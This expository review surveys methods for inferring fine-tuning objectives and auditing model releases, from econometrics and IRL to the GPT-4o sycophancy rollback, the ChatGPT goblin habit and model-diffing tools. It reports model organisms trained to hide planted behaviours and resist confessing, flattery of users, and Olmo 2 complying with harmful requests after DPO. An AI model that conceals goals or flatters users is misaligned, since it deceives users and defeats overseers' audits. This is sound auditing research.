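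Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that advertisers learn reasonably well. Their measure is regret, which compares an advertiser's average profit with what the best single bid, held fixed throughout, would have earned in hindsight. Let v be the value of a click and ε the most regret an advertiser may have. For each alternative bid b, let ΔP(b) be the change in clicks that it would have produced and ΔC(b) the change in cost. The advertiser's behaviour fits v and ε if

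v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every b.

The pairs of v and ε that pass this test form the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid rules out everything on one side of a straight line, so the set is convex, and for each ε the possible values of v form an interval.

Suppose an advertiser's actual bids brought 10 clicks a day for $8. A higher fixed bid would have brought 14 clicks for $14, and a lower one 6 clicks for $4. With zero regret, a click is worth at most $1.50 to the advertiser, because otherwise the four extra clicks would have been worth more than the extra $6. It is worth at least $1, because otherwise giving up four clicks to save $4 would have been better. Allowing 40 cents of regret a day widens the range to between $0.90 and $1.60.

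The set can also be empty at low levels of regret. If the lower bid would have cost only $1, a click would have to be worth at least $1.75 and at most $1.50, which is impossible. No value fits until the allowance reaches 50 cents a day, when a value of about $1.63 does. The data therefore set a minimum for regret as well as a range for the value.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggested that software was placing the bids. For each listing in an account, they calculated the value that implied the least regret relative to profit. In every account, the bids on almost 30 percent of listings were consistent with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly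 up to about 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers typically bid around 60 percent of their inferred value.

Assuming perfect behaviour would therefore have been wrong for most of these listings. But Microsoft didn't know the advertisers' true values, so the study could not show whether the inferred values were correct.

### Tests of the method

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check their estimates of players' values because they had assigned those values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people, in groups of five, each took part in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Each player received a value per click between 21 and 45 coins. Nisan and Noti estimated these values from the bids in the second half of each game, choosing the value that minimised each player's regret.

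In auctions with the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the regret method's typical error was 25.5 percent of the true value. Two methods that assume settled, optimal bidding had errors of 28.9 and 30.6 percent, but only the 30.6 percent error differed from the regret method's by a statistically significant amount. Under another payment rule, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy, the regret method and a simple average of the bids both had errors of 23.4 percent. The regret method's weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but errors of around a quarter of the true value are large.

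The errors were worst for players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than 50 percent. Low-value players kept overbidding to try to win better positions, which the method treated as evidence that clicks were worth more to them. Under the common payment rule, its estimates for the lowest-value players were on average 37 percent too high.

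*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) suggested two reasons why such errors might be smaller outside the laboratory. Frustrated advertisers can leave a real market, whereas players in the experiment were paid to stay. The paper also argued that minimising regret as a percentage of profit favours high values, because a given loss is a smaller percentage of a larger profit. The second reason doesn't explain Nisan and Noti's published results, because they minimised absolute regret and still overestimated the low values.

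Jalaly and colleagues also point out that the regret inferred in this way is a lower bound on the true regret, because the method picks the value that makes regret smallest. They used this bound to study estate agents bidding for advertising on the property website Zillow, which recommended a bid to each agent. Even under the value most favourable to the agent's own bidding, about half of those who ignored the recommendation would have had less regret if they had followed it.

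Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, presents the rationalizable set as a general tool for studying algorithms. Analysts may be willing to assume that regret is low without knowing how low, so Hartline infers value and regret together. The review also describes later work that extends the approach to regulating pricing algorithms, where a regulator uses market data to assess whether a seller's software is competing. Another extension, by Noti and Syrgkanis, predicted behaviour under changed conditions, such as a change in supply, better than classical methods did.

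### An illustration with warmth and accuracy

No published audit appears to have applied this idea to a pair of fine-tuned models, so the following numbers are invented. An auditor scores responses for warmth and accuracy, each from 0 to 1, on prompts like those used in training. Average warmth rises from 0.40 in the earlier model to 0.60 in the later one, and accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The auditor assumes that the objective was a weighted sum of the two, with weights w on warmth and 1 − w on accuracy, neither of them negative, and ignores the KL penalty for now.

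The earlier model was certainly available, since the developer could have skipped the training. If the later model scores at least as high,

0.20w − 0.05(1 − w) ≥ 0,

so w is at least 0.20. Nothing yet limits it from above, and the objective could have been warmth alone. Now suppose the developer also trained a candidate with a warmth of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, and rejected it. If the later model scores at least as high as this candidate,

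−0.20w + 0.15(1 − w) ≥ 0,

so w is at most 0.43. Accuracy therefore had the larger weight, even though it fell during training. Someone who looked only at the direction of the changes might have concluded that training penalised accuracy.

Allowing a slack of ε in both comparisons widens the range.

| Slack ε | Lowest weight on warmth | Highest weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
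| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.57 |

The breakdown point is 0.025 for the conclusion that accuracy had the larger weight and 0.05 for the conclusion that warmth had some weight.

The KL penalty leaves the lower limit on w valid but can make the upper limit wrong. The earlier model has no penalty, so the later model's gain must also offset its own penalty. If that penalty was 0.02, w must be at least 0.28, so the limit of 0.20 still holds but is no longer the tightest possible. If the rejected candidate had moved further from the earlier model and its penalty was 0.03 higher than the later model's, it could have been rejected for that reason, and w could be as high as 0.51.

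The upper limit also depends on who rejected the candidate and why. If staff compared the finished models by hand, the inequality describes their preferences, which may differ from the reward used in training. They may also have rejected it for something the auditor didn't measure, such as slow responses, a hidden-factor problem that Pakes and colleagues describe. Using saved checkpoints from the same run avoids the question of staff preferences if the developer simply released the last one.

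The list of alternatives must not include models that training couldn't have produced. If it included a model with warmth and accuracy both at 0.80, that model would beat the later model on both features, and no weights would fit with a slack below 0.05. The auditor might then blame poor training when the mistake was including an impossible model.

Even genuine alternatives can give conflicting bounds on w. Suppose the developer also rejected a candidate with a warmth of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.74. With no slack, w can be at most 0.09 given this rejection, but the comparison with the earlier model requires at least 0.20. The smallest slack that satisfies both bounds is about 0.008, with a w of 0.17. As in the Zillow study, this slack is only a lower bound on the true shortfall. If the true w was 0.40, the released model scored 0.034 below this candidate.

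Research on inverse reinforcement learning combines evidence from several imperfect agents in a similar way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a maximum shortfall for each agent and keeps only the rewards that fit every agent. Adding an agent shrinks this set if the agent does things that no other agent did and its assumed shortfall is small enough. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) similarly find that adding imperfect experts to an optimal one can greatly reduce the number of compatible rewards. An auditor could use several models trained on the same objective in the same way, but assuming too small a shortfall for any of them could exclude the true reward.

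### Why behaviour cannot supply the limit

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows why behaviour alone can't determine how large δ or ε should be. A "planner" in this paper is the rule that turns an agent's reward into its behaviour, including any mistakes the agent makes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Complete knowledge of the behaviour therefore rules out no reward, and watching the agent in more environments need not help.

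Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that are hardly more complicated than the behaviour itself:

- The agent ignores its reward, which is zero for everything.
- The agent maximises its immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
- The agent minimises its immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.

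More generally, reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program, so these results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person's wants and mistakes would be more complicated than these three. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't provide these assumptions.

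That argument was about people, but it also applies when the training process is the planner. The implicit reward explains any later model with a δ of zero. The opposite reward explains it equally well if training pushed the model away from the behavior it was supposed to reward. With no limit on δ, every reward fits. Contradictions between models can therefore show that δ or ε is above some minimum, but they can't establish a maximum. Choosing the smallest slack that fits is an assumption too, and it can make a persistent mistake look like a preference, as with the low-value bidders.

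An auditor has an advantage over someone studying people, because the training process is a program that people wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win the money, or to lose it to him because she hopes to seduce him. Her decision is the same either way, but her reasoning would reveal her motive. To win, she would estimate her chances from the cards and stay in when they are good, whereas to lose, she would judge Bob's hand from his behaviour and stay in when she expects him to win. Training code can likewise show that the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, which rules out the reversed explanation, provided the developer really used that code.

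An experiment could estimate how far a run fell short, which can't be determined from the code alone. The developer could train the same earlier model with the same code and settings, but on a reward that the auditor wrote. Because the auditor knows this reward, the shortfall is much easier to measure. The estimate applies to the original run only if the undisclosed reward was about as easy to learn. Repeating the original run is less informative, because comparing the two runs wouldn't reveal an error they share, such as a biased estimate of the KL penalty.

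Training records can also show how far the released model fell short of the best available. If the average penalised score rose by 0.03 between the released checkpoint and a later one that the developer discarded, the shortfall was at least 0.03. In the warmth example, a shortfall of 0.03 would undo the conclusion that accuracy had the larger weight, but not the conclusion that warmth had some weight.

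## When one release changes several things at once

A new version of a model usually combines new rewards, new training examples and often a new system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The methods described so far treat fine-tuning as the pursuit of a single objective. Comparing the new version with the old one shows the combined effect of all the changes. To learn what one change did, an auditor needs to know how the new model would behave without it, but possibly nobody has trained such a model.

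### The effect of a single change

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a training stage with potential outcomes, the standard statistical framework for causal questions. For any measure of behaviour, the effect of a stage is

(behaviour of the final model) − (behaviour of the model that would exist if training had skipped that stage).

Only the final model exists, so the second term has to come from an estimate or a new training run. The same definition applies to a reward, a dataset or a system prompt.

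Suppose an update adds a reward based on user ratings and a batch of new training examples. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Flattering responses |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 5% |
| New reward only | 7% |
| New examples only | 6% |
| Both changes | 20% |

The update raised flattery by 15 points. By the definition above, the reward's effect is 20 − 6 = 14 points and the examples' effect is 20 − 7 = 13 points, for a total of 27. Added separately to the old model, the reward raises flattery by 2 points and the examples raise it by 1, for a total of 3. Neither total is 15 because 12 of the 15 points appear only when the two changes are made together.

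Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which the developer could add them credits the reward with 8 points and the examples with 7. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The two values always sum to the total, but they do so by splitting the interaction equally, which is a convention.

An auditor who has only the two released versions knows that the flattery rate rose from 5 to 20 percent. The reward's effect is 20 minus the unknown rate for "new examples only", so with no further assumptions it is between −80 and 20 points. If neither change ever reduces flattery, the unknown rate is between 5 and 20 percent, and the effect is between 0 and 15 points. The same range applies to the effect of the new examples. Both effects could be 15 points if each change does nothing without the other, or both could be zero if either change alone is enough to raise the rate to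 20 percent.

Different sources of training data can produce the same behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* studies Olmo 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2, and reports that many behaviours from supervised fine-tuning reappear when a model trains only on coding examples or only on reasoning examples. Refusal was the main exception. Removing one source of data would have little effect on the behaviours that reappear, even though that source could have produced them by itself.

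Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an update adds two rewards, training is optimal, and each reward gives the same bonus to every flattering response. One bonus would double the odds of flattery and the other would triple them, so together they would multiply the odds by six. If the rate of flattery starts at 5 percent, it rises to 9.5 percent with the first reward, 13.6 percent with the second and 24 percent with both. The rewards interact in percentage points but not in log-odds. In the table, the separate changes multiply the odds by about 1.4 and 1.2 but together multiply them by 4.75, so they interact on both scales.

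To avoid retraining, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of removing each training step from records of the original run, then add up the estimates for all the steps in a stage. This takes little enough computation to use on large networks, and it identified stages that had introduced misleading correlations into image classifiers and toxicity detectors. But adding up estimates can't account for interactions. Correct estimates of 14 and 13 points for the two removals in the table would add up to 27 points, but the true effect of removing both is 15.

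### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reverting to the previous version three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The update it discusses included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

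A weaker check on flattery can look like a reward for it. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a plain one, and user ratings score it 1 point above. The old objective uses only the primary signal. The new one gives the primary signal a weight of 0.6 and the ratings a weight of 0.4, so flattery now costs 0.2 points instead of 1. If the developer trains both versions to the optimum from the same base model, with the same β, then

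log π1(y|x) − log π0(y|x) = [r1(x,y) − r0(x,y)]/β + constant,

where r0 and r1 are the old and new rewards. With β equal to 1, the odds of the flattering response against the plain one are 2.2 times as high in the new version. An auditor who assumed that training had started from the old version would infer a reward of 0.8 for flattery, although both objectives penalised it. This mistake is easy to make, because OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, and two successive releases may therefore have a common ancestor without one having been trained from the other.

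OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that informed the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The good A/B result was weak evidence against sycophancy because these tests partly use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on them.

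OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Its account includes no results from models trained with one of the changes left out, and the rollback could not show the effect of any single change because it removed them all at once. OpenAI had also altered the system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, a day before starting the rollback. Anyone who sampled ChatGPT in between would have measured the update and the new prompt together.

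OpenAI's practice of testing adjustments separately suggests a check that requires no new training. A developer that still has the candidate models with one change each can measure sycophancy in all of them. In the invented example, these measurements would fill in the two middle rows of the table and reveal the interaction. With three or more changes, they would show the total size of the interactions but not which changes were responsible.

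Some changes in behaviour don't come from training. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about worse responses to three separate changes that affected its coding tool and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes them as product changes that affected different users at different times. Users therefore reported very different symptoms. Anthropic's programming interface, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. An auditor who compared versions only through the coding tool might have attributed the decline to fine-tuning. Running the same prompts through the programming interface would have exposed the error.

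### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI investigated why goblins, gremlins and other creatures had begun to appear in its models' metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this largely to training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. The investigation used several kinds of evidence, only some of which an outside auditor could have obtained.

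| Evidence | Finding | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts before and after the launch of GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Outputs |
| Word counts by personality | Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Outputs, and the personality behind each |
| Reward scores for different outputs on the same task | The Nerdy reward tended to favour creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Training outputs and reward scores |
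| Word counts during training | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken during training |
| Search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data | Many examples contained creature words | Training data |

The figures imply that "goblin" mentions were about 78 times as frequent, per response, under the Nerdy setting as under all others combined. This alone doesn't show that training rewarded goblins. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness, and newer models might have followed that prompt more closely. Reward scores could separate the two explanations, and they suggested that the source was the reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style.

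The 76.2 percent figure is the share of datasets in which responses with creature words scored higher, but it doesn't show how much higher. Responses that mention goblins may also be more playful otherwise, so the reward might have favoured playfulness in general, a problem that also arises with warmth and agreement. OpenAI could test this by replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again.

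### Difference-in-differences

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions also rose without the prompt. Economists often use difference-in-differences to study situations like this, where a policy applies to one group but not another. They subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group the policy covers, which is meant to remove whatever would have happened anyway.

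This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, an assumption known as parallel trends. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) examines when this assumption depends on the scale of measurement. In the following invented example, the answer depends on the scale.

| Responses | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log rate |
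|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 1% | 4% | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| Without the prompt | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Difference | | | 2.97 | 0 |

The reward appears to explain nearly all of the rise with the prompt when the change is measured in levels, but none of it when the change is measured in logs. The results differ because the two calculations assume different things about how the rate with the prompt would have changed if the model had been trained without the reward. Parallel trends in levels means that it would have risen by 0.03 percentage points, to 1.03 percent, while parallel trends in logs means that it would have quadrupled, to 4 percent. Both assumptions could hold only if the two rates had started out equal or would not have changed.

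*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that if parallel trends holds in levels, it generally fails in logs, with random assignment the main exception. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that the assumption holds under every rescaling of the outcome only if treatment is randomly assigned, outcomes would have been stable over time, or the population mixes these two cases. They also show that for yes-or-no outcomes, if the assumption holds on one scale, it holds on all of them. The auditor in the goblin example still has to choose a scale, even though each response either mentions goblins or doesn't, because this result covers rescaling each response's score, such as replacing 0 and 1 with 0 and 10, but not taking the log of a whole group's rate.

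Sometimes the data can rule out the assumption of parallel trends in levels. If mentions without the prompt had fallen by 2 percentage points, the assumption would imply that a rate starting at 1 percent would have fallen to −1 percent, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna applied a similar check to minimum-wage data from 2007 to 2015. When applied to the number of people at each wage, the assumption implied negative employment between about $5 and $7 an hour.

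Comparing the logs of the rates is misleading here, although the exponential tilt might seem to favour it. Under that formula, an equal bonus for a rare behaviour multiplies its rate by about the same factor everywhere, so the equal factors in the table imply that training rewarded creature words as much without the prompt as with it. OpenAI knew this was false because it had applied the reward only with the prompt, but an auditor who saw only the two versions could not know that.

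### When the comparison group changes too

Difference-in-differences also requires that the policy not affect the comparison group. Responses with and without the Nerdy prompt come from the same network, so training on one kind can change the other. Economists call such effects spillovers. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), most applied studies assume there are none, and spillovers remain one of the main unresolved problems in evaluating policies.

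Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, works out the resulting error. If parallel trends would have held without the policy,

difference-in-differences = (total effect on the covered group) − (average spillover onto the comparison group).

Suppose the reward caused every change in the goblin example. Its total effect with the prompt is 3 points and the spillover is 0.03 points, so the estimate of 2.97 is nearly right. In logs, the total effect and the spillover are both 1.39, so the estimate is zero. The estimate in levels is accurate only because goblins were so rare without the prompt. If the rate without the prompt had risen from 0.5 to 2 percent, the estimate would have been 1.5 points, half the true effect.

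An auditor who doesn't know how much of the rise without the prompt was spillover can report a range for what the rate with the prompt would have been without the reward. If anywhere from none to all of the rise was spillover, that range is 1 to 1.03 percent under parallel trends in levels and 1 to 4 percent under parallel trends in logs.

OpenAI interpreted the near-equal rises in its data as a sign that the habit of using creature words had transferred from Nerdy training to other responses. The reward scores make this plausible because they show a cause that was active under the Nerdy prompt. But something else in training that favoured creature words everywhere could also have raised both rates in proportion. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

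Butts recommends a distant comparison group when spillovers fade with distance. His examples include the US Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with areas less than 1,000 feet away and found no statistically significant effect on poverty. Another compared them with places whose applications had failed, most of them far from any zone, and found significant reductions. Butts points out that both results make sense if the zones also helped nearby areas.

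It is less clear which prompts are far from one another. OpenAI's chart, as reported in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, gives some indication. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, "goblin" mentions rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. The effect seems to fade as the style becomes less playful, although people who choose different personalities may also ask about different things. These proportional rises are far from equal, unlike those OpenAI measured during training. Comparing Nerdy with the default personality on a log scale would therefore show a large effect in ChatGPT traffic but almost none in the training samples.

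Spillovers can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common, developers reuse the resulting outputs as training examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. "The model that would have existed without the reward" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean GPT-5.5 trained on the same examples, or on the examples that an unrewarded predecessor would have written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later drop in mentions would not show which step mattered more.

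### Changing only the training objective

Separate training runs don't share a network, so they avoid most of these spillovers. A developer can train two models that differ in one respect and compare them.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives using the same tasks, optimiser settings and starting models. The objectives included plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty, DPO, and ORPO, which adds a preference comparison to the supervised objective. Another, inoculation prompting, inserts explicit requests for bad behaviour into some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The tasks covered mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and none was harmful.

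After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, models trained with different objectives were similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. From about 200,000 tokens, their vulnerability diverged. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training with inoculation prompting, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 73.5 percent of test problems, and 9.3 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. With ORPO, it solved 60 percent, and 8.7 percent of attempts succeeded. At the largest amounts of training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting also made models agree more often with statements typical of narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic people. ORPO and the KL penalty did not significantly change how often models agreed with them.

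Averaged across all budgets and attacks, the attack success rate against the mathematics models was 8.5 percent after plain supervised fine-tuning and 11.5 percent with the KL penalty, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the penalty as limiting vulnerability. On the other three tasks, the differences between objectives were within the margins of error.

The comparison with ORPO and DPO also changes more than the objective. Both methods need a rejected response for each prompt, and Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe responses as the rejected ones. This added safety information that plain supervised fine-tuning did not have, so ORPO's low vulnerability could come from its formula, the extra data or both. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with and without the KL penalty isolates the effect of the objective better, because the examples are the same.

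The results show that two objectives that are nearly indistinguishable after a short run can be easy to tell apart after a long one. They also show that some changes in behaviour come from the training method. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that supervised fine-tuning shifts models' safety, factuality and controllability more than reinforcement learning with automatic checks does. An auditor who sees such a shift can't assume that the developer rewarded it.

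### Removing data from an open pipeline

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments on a commercial model, but they can on Olmo because Ai2 (2026) publishes the model's preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. Researchers can change one component, retrain and compare the result with the official model.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used this access to investigate a safety problem in Olmo 2. Before DPO training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. For Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers looked for the training examples responsible:

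1. Take prompts on which the two versions respond differently, and record the earlier version's activations while it reads each response.
2. Average the differences between these activations to get a single direction for the change in behaviour.
3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs in the training data, calculate the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences match the direction from step 2.

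The highest-ranked pairs were mostly ones in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it. To check that these pairs mattered, Goodfire repeated the DPO training from the same checkpoint. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63 percent compared with retraining on the full data. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 percent. Twenty language models had written the training responses, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful responses by 84 percent.

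The reductions of 63 and 84 percent are effects in the sense defined at the start of this section. They can't be shares of blame, because they add up to more than 100 percent, which happens because the two sets of data overlap or interact. The retraining makes the finding causal, since a ranking alone shows only that some examples resemble the change.

Bhalla and colleagues later tried to predict the effects of training on Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, before training a model on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many recognisable concepts, to find which concepts distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They then trained a Llama model on the data and compared its outputs before and after. Predictions for broad groups of responses accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much each concept changed. Predictions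 for specific kinds of prompt accounted for 58 percent, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a change that a broad comparison can miss. Sycophancy hardly changed overall, but the trained model had begun to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. An auditor who saw only the average would have concluded that training had not affected sycophancy.

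Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately gave a model a habit of mentioning goblins by rewriting 5 percent of its training examples to mention them. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a set of standard tests. Because the researchers had chosen the cause, they could check whether their remedies worked. Several did, including subtracting a score for the unwanted trait from the reward.

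Remedies for habits that arose naturally were less precise. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. They also tried to prevent four undesirable behaviours that appeared only with specific prompts, but only one declined by a statistically significant amount, the invention of web links on sensitive topics. Filtering out examples of a questionable type of fan fiction didn't stop DPO from making it more common. The earlier supervised training data contained many more such examples, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

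Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Testing two changes this way requires four models, and testing ten requires 1,024. Leaving out each of ten changes once requires only ten extra runs, but if two changes can each produce the behaviour alone, removing either one would show no effect. A developer could look for such pairs by also training ten models with one change each, then comparing the effect of adding each change with the effect of removing it. If those two effects differ by more than repeated runs of the same recipe do, the change interacts with something else in the release.

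## Finding the differences, and bounding what was not tested

All the bounds so far start from measured contrasts. An auditor who never tests recipes has no equation about recipes, and can miss a change there however carefully they analyse everything else. The change in Olmo 2 was easy to miss in this way because it appeared only with certain formatting instructions. An audit therefore needs methods that search for changes nobody thought to test, and a way to state how large any remaining changes could be.

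### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can't score a search method on an ordinary commercial release, because nobody has a complete list of what changed. Instead, they use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known unusual behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

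For each behaviour, they trained some models on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by imitating answers that reveal nothing or by a method that also penalises confessions. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

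The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. On models that had learned from transcripts and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Agents also sometimes misread good evidence. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and agents with summaries describing this still mistook it for sycophancy.

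Outside a benchmark, an auditor with ten guesses would not know which, if any, was right, so the list is not an identified set.

Most of these tools examine only the later model. The following methods compare it with a second model, usually the earlier version.

| Method | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Token scores on ordinary text | Logits of both versions, which must use the same tokens |
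| Activation differences | Internal activations on ordinary text | Weights of both versions |
| Perplexity differencing | Probabilities of text that the later model wrote | Token probabilities from the later model and a reference model |
| Logit-difference amplification | Text written with the change exaggerated | Logits of both versions at every step |
| Weight truncation | The weights themselves | Weights of both versions |
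| Adversarial decoding | Text written with the contrast between two models exaggerated | Logits of the later model and a reference model |

### Searching with ordinary text

*Diff Mining* requires no questions. Both versions read the same web pages, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 pages, and at each position the auditor calculates how much fine-tuning changed the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The auditor then does the following:

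1. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
2. Count how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists.
3. Report the 100 most frequent tokens.

A token's log-probability equals its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token at that position, so ranking tokens by their change in logit gives the same order as ranking them by their log-ratio.

Researchers had trained a model to hold and then hide 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and this method partly recovered those biases. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and "chocolate" appeared in 12.5 percent of the lists. "AI" appeared in about 60 percent, which pointed to the theme all the beliefs share.

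The choice of text affects what the method finds. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, matching a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish responses. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", matching a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore run the method on several kinds of text. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. Without it, an auditor would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" mixed in with numerals and words like "with" and "at".

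When a release changes several things, a single list mixes them together. *Diff Mining* can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. The auditor puts the largest increases in logits into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates it as

M ≈ WH,

where each row of H is a topic, described by its weight on every token, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another. One test used a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. The factorisation produced one topic of baking words in English and Chinese, and another made up mostly of coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings of the training documents. Fine-tuning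 had really made those fragments more likely, but nobody had intended it to.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also starts from unrelated web text, but compares the models' activations. The researchers averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts and decoded the average into words related to the fine-tuning data. When they added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary questions, the answers resembled that data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

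They tested the method on 33 model organisms. An agent that saw the method's results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model identified the broad training objective for 91 percent of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39 percent with 50 prompts.

### Bringing out rare behaviour

In perplexity differencing, the auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages or code and has the later model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The auditor then looks for continuations with low perplexity under the later model and high perplexity under a reference model. A text's perplexity under a model is 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to its tokens.

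For a text of T tokens, the two perplexities also give the log-ratio:

log-ratio = T × log(perplexity under the earlier model / perplexity under the later model).

A 50-token continuation with perplexities of 10 and 2 has a log-ratio of about 80. The method ranks texts by the difference between the perplexities rather than their ratio, so its order may differ from the order of the log-ratios.
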